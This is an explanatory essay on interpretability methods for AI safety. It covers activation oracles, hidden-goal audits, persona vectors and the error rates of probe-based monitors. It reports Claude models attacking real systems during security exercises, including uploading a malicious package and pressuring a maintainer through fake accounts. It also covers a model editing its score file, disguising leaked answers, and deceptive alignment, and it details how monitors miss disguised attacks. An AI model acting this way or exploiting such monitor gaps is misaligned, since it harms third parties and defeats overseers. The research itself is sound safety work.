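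The interpretation of the J-space comes from global workspace theory, which holds that people are conscious of information once the brain makes it available to many separate processes. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, call the work a landmark but stress that a language model has no body and no lasting memory of events. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) states that the experiments do not show whether Claude can have experiences. The causal results do not depend on the comparison with global workspace theory, and Neel Nanda has independently replicated some of the findings on an open model.

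The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also does not show how concepts relate, so a list containing "user", "object" and "delete" would not reveal whether the coding agent expected the user to object to the deletion or was following a request to delete an object. Some readouts make no sense to anyone. Gurnee and colleagues also do not claim that every sophisticated plan must pass through the J-space, because a well-practised form of misbehaviour might bypass it, as line-breaking does.

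### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

One of Lindsey's reasons for monitoring activations was that the text newer models write reveals less of their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor.

The J-lens can show such silent reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it answered without writing any steps. The intermediate result 21 reached the top of the list first, followed by 42 some layers later and then by the answer, 49. They also told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. "Nine" and then "seven" appeared in its J-space as it copied the words, although the output contained no sign of the arithmetic.

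The network's depth limits this kind of reasoning. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so a calculation that needs more consecutive steps than those layers can perform has to continue at later tokens. Beyond a certain length, the model must write down intermediate results and read them back. Removing the J-space harmed Sonnet 4.5 much less on school mathematics problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, which is some evidence that writing reduces the work done internally. If newer models can fit more steps between written words, people who monitor only the writing will miss more of the reasoning.

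Unwritten reasoning also includes a model's judgement of its situation. In an audit, Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that recorded the score. "Realistic" appeared in the J-space while the model was deciding to make the edit, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false figures. A model may also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), with or without saying so. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. So far this awareness has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

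### Models trained to read activations

A person has to spend time interpreting a list of words from the J-lens or a set of autoencoder features. Another approach is to train a second language model to do the reading and answer questions in ordinary sentences.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of four models to answer questions about the originals' activations. Their prompt to the copy, or oracle, contains a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether the text had a positive tone. Near the start of the oracle's own computation, they add an activation *v* from the original model to the oracle's activation *h* at each placeholder:

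*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

This scales *v* to the size of the activation already there, so that the oracle can handle activations from different layers. Training used about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after the activations the oracle received. For an eight-billion-parameter model, training took ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

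The hardest tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. Twenty of them gave hints about a word, such as "moon", but never said it. The oracle had not seen activations from such models in training, and the word was not in the prompt. It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On a second test, in which models secretly followed coded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. There were three secret-keeping tests and a fourth on models trained to give bad advice, and the oracles matched or beat every other method on three of the four. They were still wrong about the secret word nearly four times out of five, so any single answer needs to be checked.

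Researchers have since given oracles more input. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends using several layers at once and training on text the model wrote itself. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) receives activations from every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model.

An oracle's answer does not come with any account of how it reached it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, added one by splitting the reader into two parts. The group works at Transluce, a research lab. Its encoder turns an activation *a* into scores for 32,768 learned concepts, keeps the 16 highest and discards the rest:

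*a*′ = *W*emb TopK(*W*enc*a* + *b*)

The decoder, a copy of the model under study, receives only *a*′ and the question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many possible questions. People can inspect the 16 concepts behind each answer by reading automatically generated descriptions of the concepts.

The team first trained both parts on web text. The encoder read activations from the middle of a passage, and the decoder predicted the words that followed. This step required no labelled examples. They then trained only the decoder to answer questions about what the model had assumed about its user, such as the user's job.

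In one test, Llama 3.1 8B received the answer to a question about a very large prime number as a "top-secret shortcut". When the researchers asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, its reply was often that it had found a clever mathematical trick. The decoder was much better at revealing the hint than asking Llama was. In another test, a prompt disguised a request for dangerous instructions as a dream. Half the time, the decoder identified what the model was about to do, while every other method did so less than 30% of the time.

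The 16-concept limit makes the decoder's answers easier for people to trace but sometimes less accurate. With a more complicated disguise, removing the limit more than tripled the decoder's success, and the version without it was also the best at revealing the secret hint.

Unlike an oracle, the natural language autoencoder describes an activation without needing a question. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents it as a solution to a problem with earlier tools such as attribution graphs, whose output is itself hard to interpret. The autoencoder's reconstruction step provides a check that an ordinary oracle lacks, but it scores the description as a whole, so a description with an invented detail can still score well.

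### How researchers catch invented answers

Because an activation oracle always answers in fluent sentences, its mistakes can be hard to notice. Even a correct answer may not mean that it read anything of interest in the activation. If an activation contains enough information to reconstruct the prompt, the oracle can work out the prompt and then answer as any chatbot would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* warns that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. The secret-word test avoids the problem because even a perfect copy of the prompt would not reveal the word.

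*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study of safety questions in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. It also describes how to reduce invented answers by asking the same question several times and keeping only answers that agree. This removes random inventions but not consistent mistakes, since an oracle that learned a false association in training may repeat it every time.

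Changing the question can expose some consistent mistakes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked the oracle to choose between "evaluation" and "deployment" to find out whether a model believed it was in a test or in real use. It presented the options in both orders and averaged the results, in case the oracle favoured whichever came last. It also took activations from three depths in the network.

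An oracle's omissions are harder to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle may fail to mention a concept even when a probe could find it in the activations. The coding agent may therefore have represented an objection even if the oracle reports no sign of one.

Huang and colleagues checked their decoder's surprising answers against the concepts that the encoder had selected. When Llama refused a harmful request, it usually said that it was concerned for the user's safety. When asked whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts. But the same description also covered full stops and references to future events, so the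 concept might be active on many harmless prompts too. The agreement is weak evidence until the researchers measure how often that happens.

A second case is more convincing. Llama often outputs that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When the team asked what the model was representing apart from numbers, the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90%. As dates, 9/11 comes after 9/9. Other experimenters had already found in 2024 that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the mistake. This intervention confirmed the decoder's output and is good evidence on its own.

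### Whether an AI's explanation counts as ours

In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Jacob Steinhardt, one of Huang's co-authors, proposes training assistants to do most of the work of understanding models. He thinks people may be unable to explain whole networks from the bottom up, and that practical methods don't account enough for how networks combine simple parts. Training an assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, or to predict the results of interventions, encourages it to learn how those parts fit together. With enough data and computation, Steinhardt expects the assistant to come close to a complete understanding. People would then learn what they need by asking it questions.

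Whether a trained assistant that answers questions about a model would complete interpretability depends on the test. ARC would accept an explanation that only an algorithm can use, but it would also want an estimate deduced from the network's structure, and the assistant's answers are not deduced that way. The assistant clearly fails the requirement that a person be able to answer any question about a model without passing the question to another system. It would also fail Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that an explanation help people understand.

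The assistant is also a neural network that nobody fully understands, so using it to understand another model leaves a second model to explain. Its accurate predictions show that it has learned something about the other model, but it may have learned shortcuts that stop working in unfamiliar situations. Since an oracle is usually a copy of the model it reads, the two may have the same gaps.

Partial understanding is a lower standard, and an assistant can help people meet it. Suppose an oracle reports that the coding agent expected the user to object. The investigators do not yet understand anything new about the agent. If they then find a direction for that expectation, strengthen it, and see the agent stop deleting tests, they have tested the answer themselves, and it doesn't matter that a machine suggested it. People rely on experts similarly, checking some of what they say and trusting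 the rest according to their record. Activation oracles date from 2025, so they have a much shorter record than doctors, whose patients can rely on centuries of medical results.

Steinhardt wants to build this kind of checking into the assistants. They could make claims that people can test, and their training could reward them for how well a person performs a task after reading their answers, which would favour explanations that people can use. Asking people millions of times would be impractical, so he suggests using another language model in their place, but the assistant might then learn to write explanations that help that model instead of a human reader.

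## What aims and values a model has acquired

Suppose investigators find that the coding agent did represent that its user would object to deleting the test. They would know what it represented at that moment, but not whether it generally puts a good score ahead of what users want. That depends on what the agent is disposed to pursue, including in situations nobody has tested.

People describe such dispositions in several ways, which lead to different predictions:

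| If the agent has | It deleted the test because | In a new situation, it will |
|---|---|---|
| A habit | Training taught it to respond to failing tests by deleting them | Delete a failing test even where that lowers its score |
| A preference | It picks a false success over an honest failure when it has the choice | Make the same choice however someone words the options |
| An aim | It expected the deletion to raise its score | Find another way to raise the score if it cannot delete tests, and leave them alone if deleting them costs points |
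| A persona | It is playing a programmer who cuts corners | Cut corners in other work too, until something changes the character |

A value is an aim or preference that an agent has for its own sake. An agent that wants high scores only because they lead to deployment does not value them in this sense, and it will stop pursuing them once they no longer affect deployment. Descriptions of a model's values, persona and habits can overlap, since a persona may include aims and a habit may begin as a way of achieving one.

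Internal evidence could help to show whether an agent deletes failing tests because it has the aim of getting a high score, because of a habit, or because of a persona. An agent with an aim tends to pick the action it estimates is most likely to achieve that aim. If researchers could edit that estimate so that the agent expected deletion to lower its score, an agent with the aim should stop deleting tests, while an agent with only the habit should continue, because the failing test alone triggers the deletion. If the cause is a persona, changing one representation of the character should change several traits at once. Finding and editing a model's estimate of a consequence is difficult, so most experiments so far have used less direct tests.

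### A goal hidden on purpose

Researchers can check their methods on a model whose aim they already know. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Marks's group first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a tendency to give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws and to conceal its objective when questioned.

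The model also exploited flaws that it had only read about and had never been rewarded for exploiting. If it had learned only separate habits, it would have used only the tricks that training rewarded, so this is good evidence that it had acquired something like an aim.

Three of the four teams discovered the objective. Those three could examine the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. Autoencoders clearly provided useful leads, but the game does not show that they were necessary, because the teams had several methods at once and the training data described the flaws outright. A developer investigating an aim that arose by accident probably would not find a description of it in the data.

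In user persona sampling, one of the less demanding methods to come out of this work, an investigator has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. This does not require reading activations. The model has learned to conceal its objective when it speaks as the assistant, but it may not do so when it writes as the user.

### Audits by AI agents

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator so they could repeat the game many times. They made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They implanted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used either weaker or stronger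 training to stop the model from confessing.

The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. After questioning a model, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools:

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering vectors meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |
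| Summaries of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| A helper model that writes the openings of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| A helper model that sets up user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

None of the three best tools looks inside the model. Tools that do look inside raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and received the weaker training against confessing. On models that received the stronger training, these tools made the investigator slightly worse on average. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

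Sparse autoencoders added little overall but helped in particular cases. Without them, the investigator recognised a model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts. With sparse autoencoders, it noticed features related to AI governance, asked about them and succeeded in eight attempts. It succeeded more often with activation oracles (14 attempts) and with two of the helper-model methods (15 each).

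The investigator caused some of the failures. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators failed to use available evidence with several tools. A low score can therefore mean either that the evidence was missing or that the investigator failed to use it.

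The benchmark also measures something easier than finding an aim. "Always flatters the user" counts as a correct answer, even though it doesn't show whether the model flatters people out of habit or to get something from them. Models with implanted behaviours may also be unusually easy to investigate. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studied medical models with planted biases about race, gender or age. The more often a model put its bias into words, the more often an investigator without access to the model's internals discovered it, with a correlation of 0.79. Success on these models is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would expose an aim that a model never mentions.

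### Directions for character

Researchers can also measure a model's character directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how to compute a persona vector, a steering vector for a trait such as sycophancy. The method requires only a written description of the trait, which a program uses to collect responses that show the trait and others that don't. Researchers can use the vector to steer a model or to monitor how its character changes.

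The effects can be quite regular. *PERSONA* (2026) steered a model with such vectors at different strengths and then gave it a standard personality questionnaire. The scores changed roughly in proportion to the steering strength for every vector except "dependable", perhaps because training had already made the model about as conscientious as it could be. Questionnaire answers are limited evidence, though, because a model that describes itself as agreeable may not act that way when a task gives it a reason not to.

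Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction in models' activations that represents a chatbot's Assistant character. They had three open models answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 characters, including a lawyer, a ghost and a pirate. They got the direction by subtracting the average activation for these characters from the average for the normal Assistant. When they steered the models away from the Assistant, the models became more willing to take on other identities. Qwen 3 32B, steered this way and asked to act as a debugger, introduced itself as Alex Carter and claimed more than a decade of experience.

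Models also moved along this axis without steering. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. A model's position after each message depended mostly on the message itself, which explained 53–77% of the variation.

The further a model had drifted from the Assistant in one reply, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question in the next. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance from the Assistant accounts for only about 15–27% of the variation in harmful answers. The axis measures how far a model has moved from its usual character, but not the new character's aims. An angel and a demon, for example, are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers.

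It is still useful for control. Lu and colleagues set a minimum value τ for the activation's component along the axis and corrected anything below it:

*h*′ = *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

If the component is already above τ, the correction is zero. With well-chosen settings, the correction cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing performance on four capability tests.

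A missing persona vector doesn't show that a model lacks the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard method cannot extract a vector for some traits, but that researchers can sometimes get one from a related fine-tuned model. It recommends treating these vectors as a map of what training has encouraged or discouraged, and leaves open whether the map applies to other models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) treats them as summaries of a model's representations that don't explain the mechanism. Persona vectors are good evidence about personas, but a vector for "greedy" would not reveal what a model is trying to get or how far it would go to get it.

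### Why Claude attacked real systems

In 2026 Anthropic investigated what aims had led Claude models to attack real organisations during security exercises run by an outside partner. The models' task was to break into fictional companies and retrieve hidden information. The instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first reported three of these incidents on July 30 and attributed them largely to confusion, because the models had repeatedly written that everything was a simulation. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

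In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

Investigators considered whether confusion could explain this. They showed each piece of evidence from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged this about 1% of the time. It could therefore recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently during its task.

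They then edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan and ran it again from there. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model took the next step towards the attack in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those runs the model looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. An honest mistake about the simulation would not explain why the added signs changed the model's stated beliefs but had little effect on its actions.

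The model's behavior depended partly on its context. When investigators inserted a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task, the model stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. Its own recent actions seem to have made it more likely to continue, much as a habit would.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name. It usually said that the company was real but that it had permission to attack. Investigators tested this by adding a single piece of information to the transcript:

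| Added information | Runs in which Opus 4.7 kept accessing the company's systems |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | About 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | About 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Here a mistaken belief about permission explains much of the behaviour, although the model was reckless not to check it. A third model, an unreleased research model, started attacking neighbouring systems after its target shut down. When investigators added a permitted way to abandon an impossible task, the model took it in every run they restarted from the shutdown. A model that aimed to attack other systems, or to finish at any cost, would probably have declined that option.

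Anthropic also used a natural language autoencoder to describe Mythos 5's activations. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model described its surroundings as simulated, the autoencoder's description indicated that the surroundings were real. Using another tool, Anthropic found that activations resembling those before words such as "perhaps" were slightly more common when the model wrote that it was in a simulation (11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in similar text). These results suggest that the model had unspoken doubts, but the autoencoder can invent details, and Anthropic called the evidence weak. The investigators relied mainly on what the models did and wrote, and were less certain how to interpret the activations and the edited reruns.

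They concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but had no goals beyond the assigned task. Of the descriptions in the first table, this fits an aim that training had made too strong, with habit contributing. Mythos 5 had also missed some training that rewards a model for giving up when it meets a legitimate obstacle. An alternative version with more of this training scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

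The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that during one of its tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend treating harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even if the model writes that nothing is real.

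A model's internal features can show that it is manipulating someone without showing why. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes an early version that accidentally saw the answers to its task. It submitted a leaked answer but widened the margin of error to make it look less suspicious, while features for strategic manipulation were active. Anthropic was still fairly confident that the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal.

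### Two models that behave alike

A model may pass every safety test because it values behaving well or because good behaviour will get it deployed. Barez and colleagues warn that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to the second case, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

The two models should behave differently when good behaviour no longer helps them to be deployed. A tester could tell both that the decision to release them is final, or that the company will release whichever model earns more money by cheating customers. But a capable model may recognise this as another test and continue to behave well.

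Researchers could instead intervene on what the models represent. The study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that weakening a model's recognition of tests can make it misbehave. This could happen either with a strategic model, which behaves well in order to be deployed, or with a model that has good values and is more careful when a test reminds it of them. A better experiment would leave the recognition intact but reverse the expected consequence, so that the model represents misbehaviour as the way to be deployed. Only the strategic model should then misbehave. The same edit would distinguish an aim from a habit in the coding agent, and it is difficult for the same reason.

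In Anthropic's simulated version of the hacking exercises, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because their training improved or because they recognise that they are being evaluated.

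Recognising an artificial situation does not always make a model behave better. It seems to have restrained Sonnet 4.5, but in the hacking simulations the newer models took severely harmful actions only when they had written that the environment was simulated. Recognising a test may lead one model to act more carefully and another to act harmfully on the assumption that nobody can get hurt, so researchers cannot use one standard correction for test awareness to estimate how a model would otherwise behave.

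### Whether "values" names one thing

A sceptic could argue that these experiments look for something that does not exist. Mythos 5 respected the limits of its task just after reading a reminder but often ignored them three turns later. The models Lu's team studied changed character depending on the latest message. On this view, a model has many tendencies that depend on context, and "its values" is only a loose name for them. Looking for the part of the model that holds its values would then be a mistake, like looking for a transistor specific to Donkey Kong in a chip that runs many games.

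One reply draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts what it does. Similarly, no single molecule has a temperature, but temperature is real and useful for prediction. The model in the hidden-goal game meets Dennett's standard, because knowing its objective, unlike knowing a list of its known tricks, would let someone predict that it would exploit flaws it had never been rewarded for exploiting in training.

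By the same standard, neither "Mythos 5 values staying within its limits" nor "Mythos 5 does not care about limits" is a good description, because an accurate one has to include how recently the model read about its limits. The sceptic is therefore right about some models and values, and the reply is right about others. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and the same question arises for values.

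Researchers can more easily test whether a particular value corresponds to a single internal representation. If editing one representation changes the relevant choices across many unrelated situations, the value has an internal counterpart that researchers can monitor. If each situation requires a different edit, the value's name may still help people predict the model's behavior, but monitoring one representation will miss most of what the name covers.

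## What partial understanding cannot rule out

Suppose a monitor for cheating fires just before a coding agent deletes a test, and an intervention confirms that the agent relied on the representation the monitor detected. The investigators then know that this representation is present in the agent. If the monitor had not fired, they would know much less, because the agent might be honest or might cheat in a way the monitor misses.

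### Why absence is harder to show

One confirmed case is enough to show that a model can deceive, and nothing in the rest of the model can overturn it. The argument that a model has no tendency to deceive needs four premises:

1. Researchers know every form that the tendency could take inside the model.
2. Their method detects each of those forms.
3. They have checked every part of the model that could contain it, including combinations of parts.
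4. They have checked on inputs that would activate it, or can show that no such inputs exist.

Finding nothing shows that nothing is there only if all four premises hold. A complete explanation would establish all four. Partial understanding usually establishes only the premise about detection, and only for the forms researchers have thought of.

Even that premise can fail when the inputs change. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe missed 14% of short attacks, but it missed 99% when the researchers placed attacks inside very long prompts full of ordinary computer code. Someone who knew only the first figure would have been reassured when the probe flagged nothing. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding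 may fail unexpectedly.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) asks whether researchers would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could rule out deception. One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, without having to show that the rest was harmless. Nanda answered that current explanations can carry unexplained information into the part that researchers believe they understand, and that he mainly doubted whether anyone could reach 99.9%. The discarded part might also be important to the model's performance, since replacing a single layer's activations with an autoencoder's copies can make a model much weaker.

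### Assurance without proof

A developer who has to decide whether to release a model does not need proof that it is safe, only good evidence that the risk is small. Part of that evidence can be statistical. If *n* independent runs produce no failures, the failure rate *p* is, with 95% confidence, below the value at which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which is about 3/*n*. A million clean runs therefore limit the rate to about three in a million, and nobody has to know anything about the model's internals. But the limit applies only to inputs like those in the test, and only to failures that the testers would notice. It is much less informative about a model that recognises tests. Three in a million can also be too many, because it allows 3,000 failures in a billion runs.

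Several imperfect checks can provide more assurance than one. If two monitors each miss 5% of bad cases and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.25%. If instead 1% of bad cases defeat both monitors for the same reason, and the rest of their misses are independent, both miss about 1.2%. Adding a weak check that fails for different reasons from the existing ones can therefore help more than adding a strong check that shares their weaknesses.

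Some evidence suggests that probes fail for different reasons than monitors that read text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared a probe on Claude's activations with two text classifiers, which are separate language models that read the conversation, on hired testers' attempts to get dangerous information out of the model. The text classifiers' scores agreed more with each other than with the probe's. Combining the probe with one text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers.

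Other probes are less independent of the model's own behaviour than they seem. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 15 open models on reworded requests. The better readings of a model's activations just before it replied caught 44% of harmful requests, while the model itself refused 32%, at the same rate of false alarms. But the gain largely followed the model's own decision to refuse, and part of it came from refusals that the researchers' keyword search had failed to count. A probe like this will tend to miss requests that the model is fully willing to answer, which is when a second check matters most. Readings taken earlier, at the end of the request, were more independent of the decision to refuse but caught fewer harmful requests than the model refused.

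### One real flag in 106

Suppose a detector catches 95% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that one transcript in 10,000 is bad. A million transcripts would divide up like this:

| | Bad | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are real, or about one in 106. In general, if the detector catches a share *s* of bad transcripts and flags a share *f* of harmless ones, and a share *p* of all transcripts are bad, then

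P(bad, given a flag) = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The false alarms dominate because there are so many more harmless transcripts to be wrong about.

Whether this detector is worth running depends on what happens after a flag. If every flag blocks a user, the detector interrupts about 105 harmless conversations for each bad one, which few companies would accept. If a flag only sends the transcript to a reviewer, about one in every 106 transcripts the reviewer reads is bad, compared with one in 10,000 without the detector. At $5 a review, each real case costs about $530 to find, which is cheap for attempted sabotage but expensive for a rude remark.

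A second check makes the flags far more useful. If an equally accurate detector with independent errors checks only the flagged transcripts, about 90 bad and 100 harmless ones remain flagged, so nearly half of the final flags are correct. The second detector can be slow and expensive to run because it checks only 1% of the traffic.

The detector is also useful for finding out whether a model ever attempts sabotage, since one confirmed flag shows that it does. It is less useful for showing that a model never does. In the example, only one in about 198,000 unflagged transcripts is bad, but this assumes that the detector catches 95% of bad transcripts. Researchers can measure that rate only on bad transcripts they already know about.

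False alarms also accumulate when an agent takes many steps. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe for detecting when a recruited agent gives in and leaks information. The probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls and flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent refused. If a probe flagged 5% of calls independently, about 69% of episodes would contain at least one flag, but the actual figure was 59% because flags tend to cluster. About 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks, much more than one in 106, but only because leaks were far more common in this test than one in 10,000.

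### Measured error rates

Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a text classifier, which upheld fewer than one in 100 of those flags, so the combined system flagged 0.05% of the traffic. Nobody knows how much of the traffic was harmful, so these figures do not measure how much the system missed. The false-alarm rate was at most about 0.05%, even if every final flag was a mistake. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier version that ran a text classifier on everything.

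Google DeepMind also uses probes in Gemini. The findings of Kramár and colleagues informed that deployment, but their published error rates come from test sets, not live traffic. When they set the flagging threshold, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. They also recommend letting a language model decide the uncertain cases, which were about 8% of cases in one setup.

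Reflection AI, which develops open models, tested a newer probe on its model Beam. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, report that the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7% by reading the text. Both used thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false (*Telling FIBS*, 2026). In one test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal. Only one was lying, so a monitor that read only the text could not have told them apart. An earlier 2026 study had found probes ineffective in this setting, but these probes did well.

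| Probe | Bad cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Kramár and colleagues) | 8.6% of short attacks, 26% of attacks spread over several messages, 42% of attacks that another model had disguised | 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of harmless questions about security |
| Beam (Alfano and colleagues) | 6.9% of harmful passages | 5.4% of harmless test transcripts, 0.56% of harmless coding sessions |
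| Hidden-goal denials (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | 6% of false denials | 3% of true denials |

A probe's error rate can depend heavily on its inputs. Beam's probe flagged about ten times as many harmless transcripts in one collection as in another, and the Gemini probe missed five times as many disguised attacks as plain ones. The rows don't rank the probes, because each probe had a different task.

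An average can also hide the failures that matter most, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one undetected success. When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Beam, the probe cut the share of attacks that succeeded undetected from 8.27% to 0.56%. But for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours in the test, at least one successful attack still went undetected.

The hidden-goal result also shows that failing to find a sign of a lie does not prove there is none. Researchers who had seen only the earlier study might have concluded that the models' activations contained no usable sign of the lie. They did contain one, but finding it took more varied training data and a more flexible probe.

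### Amodei and Nanda on reliable detection

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a much more ambitious goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic wanted to reach the point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei compared the long-term aim to an MRI scan, a check-up that would probably reveal faults such as tendencies to lie or seek power. He thought this very likely to be achieved within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful AI might arrive sooner. His main argument was that a deceptive model can behave well, so good behaviour is not reliable evidence of honesty.

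Nanda accepted this argument at first but rejected it later the same year. He thinks its proponents take the flaws of behavioural tests seriously but assume that interpretability has no equally deep ones. Current interpretability methods miss things, and researchers have no known correct answers to check their results against. Models also contain a long tail of messy special cases, and a capable model might learn to make its internals harder to read. Nanda suggests that a highly reliable safeguard would have perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubts that any current research, on internals or behaviour, will achieve that for AI far more capable than people. He still wants to use interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

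Amodei's and Nanda's positions are closer than they look. A method that detected nine out of ten kinds of problem would meet Amodei's goal, but Nanda's objection would still stand if the tenth kind was strategic deception. They disagree mainly about how much the methods can improve on the hardest problems, and Nanda admits that he cannot predict what huge numbers of AI researchers might discover.

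Amodei's target date for reliably detecting most model problems has not passed, and Anthropic can cite its probes and the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as progress. But tools for examining a model's internals added little in audits of the models that were best at hiding their behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from full decomposition. On the published evidence, the target still looks some way off.

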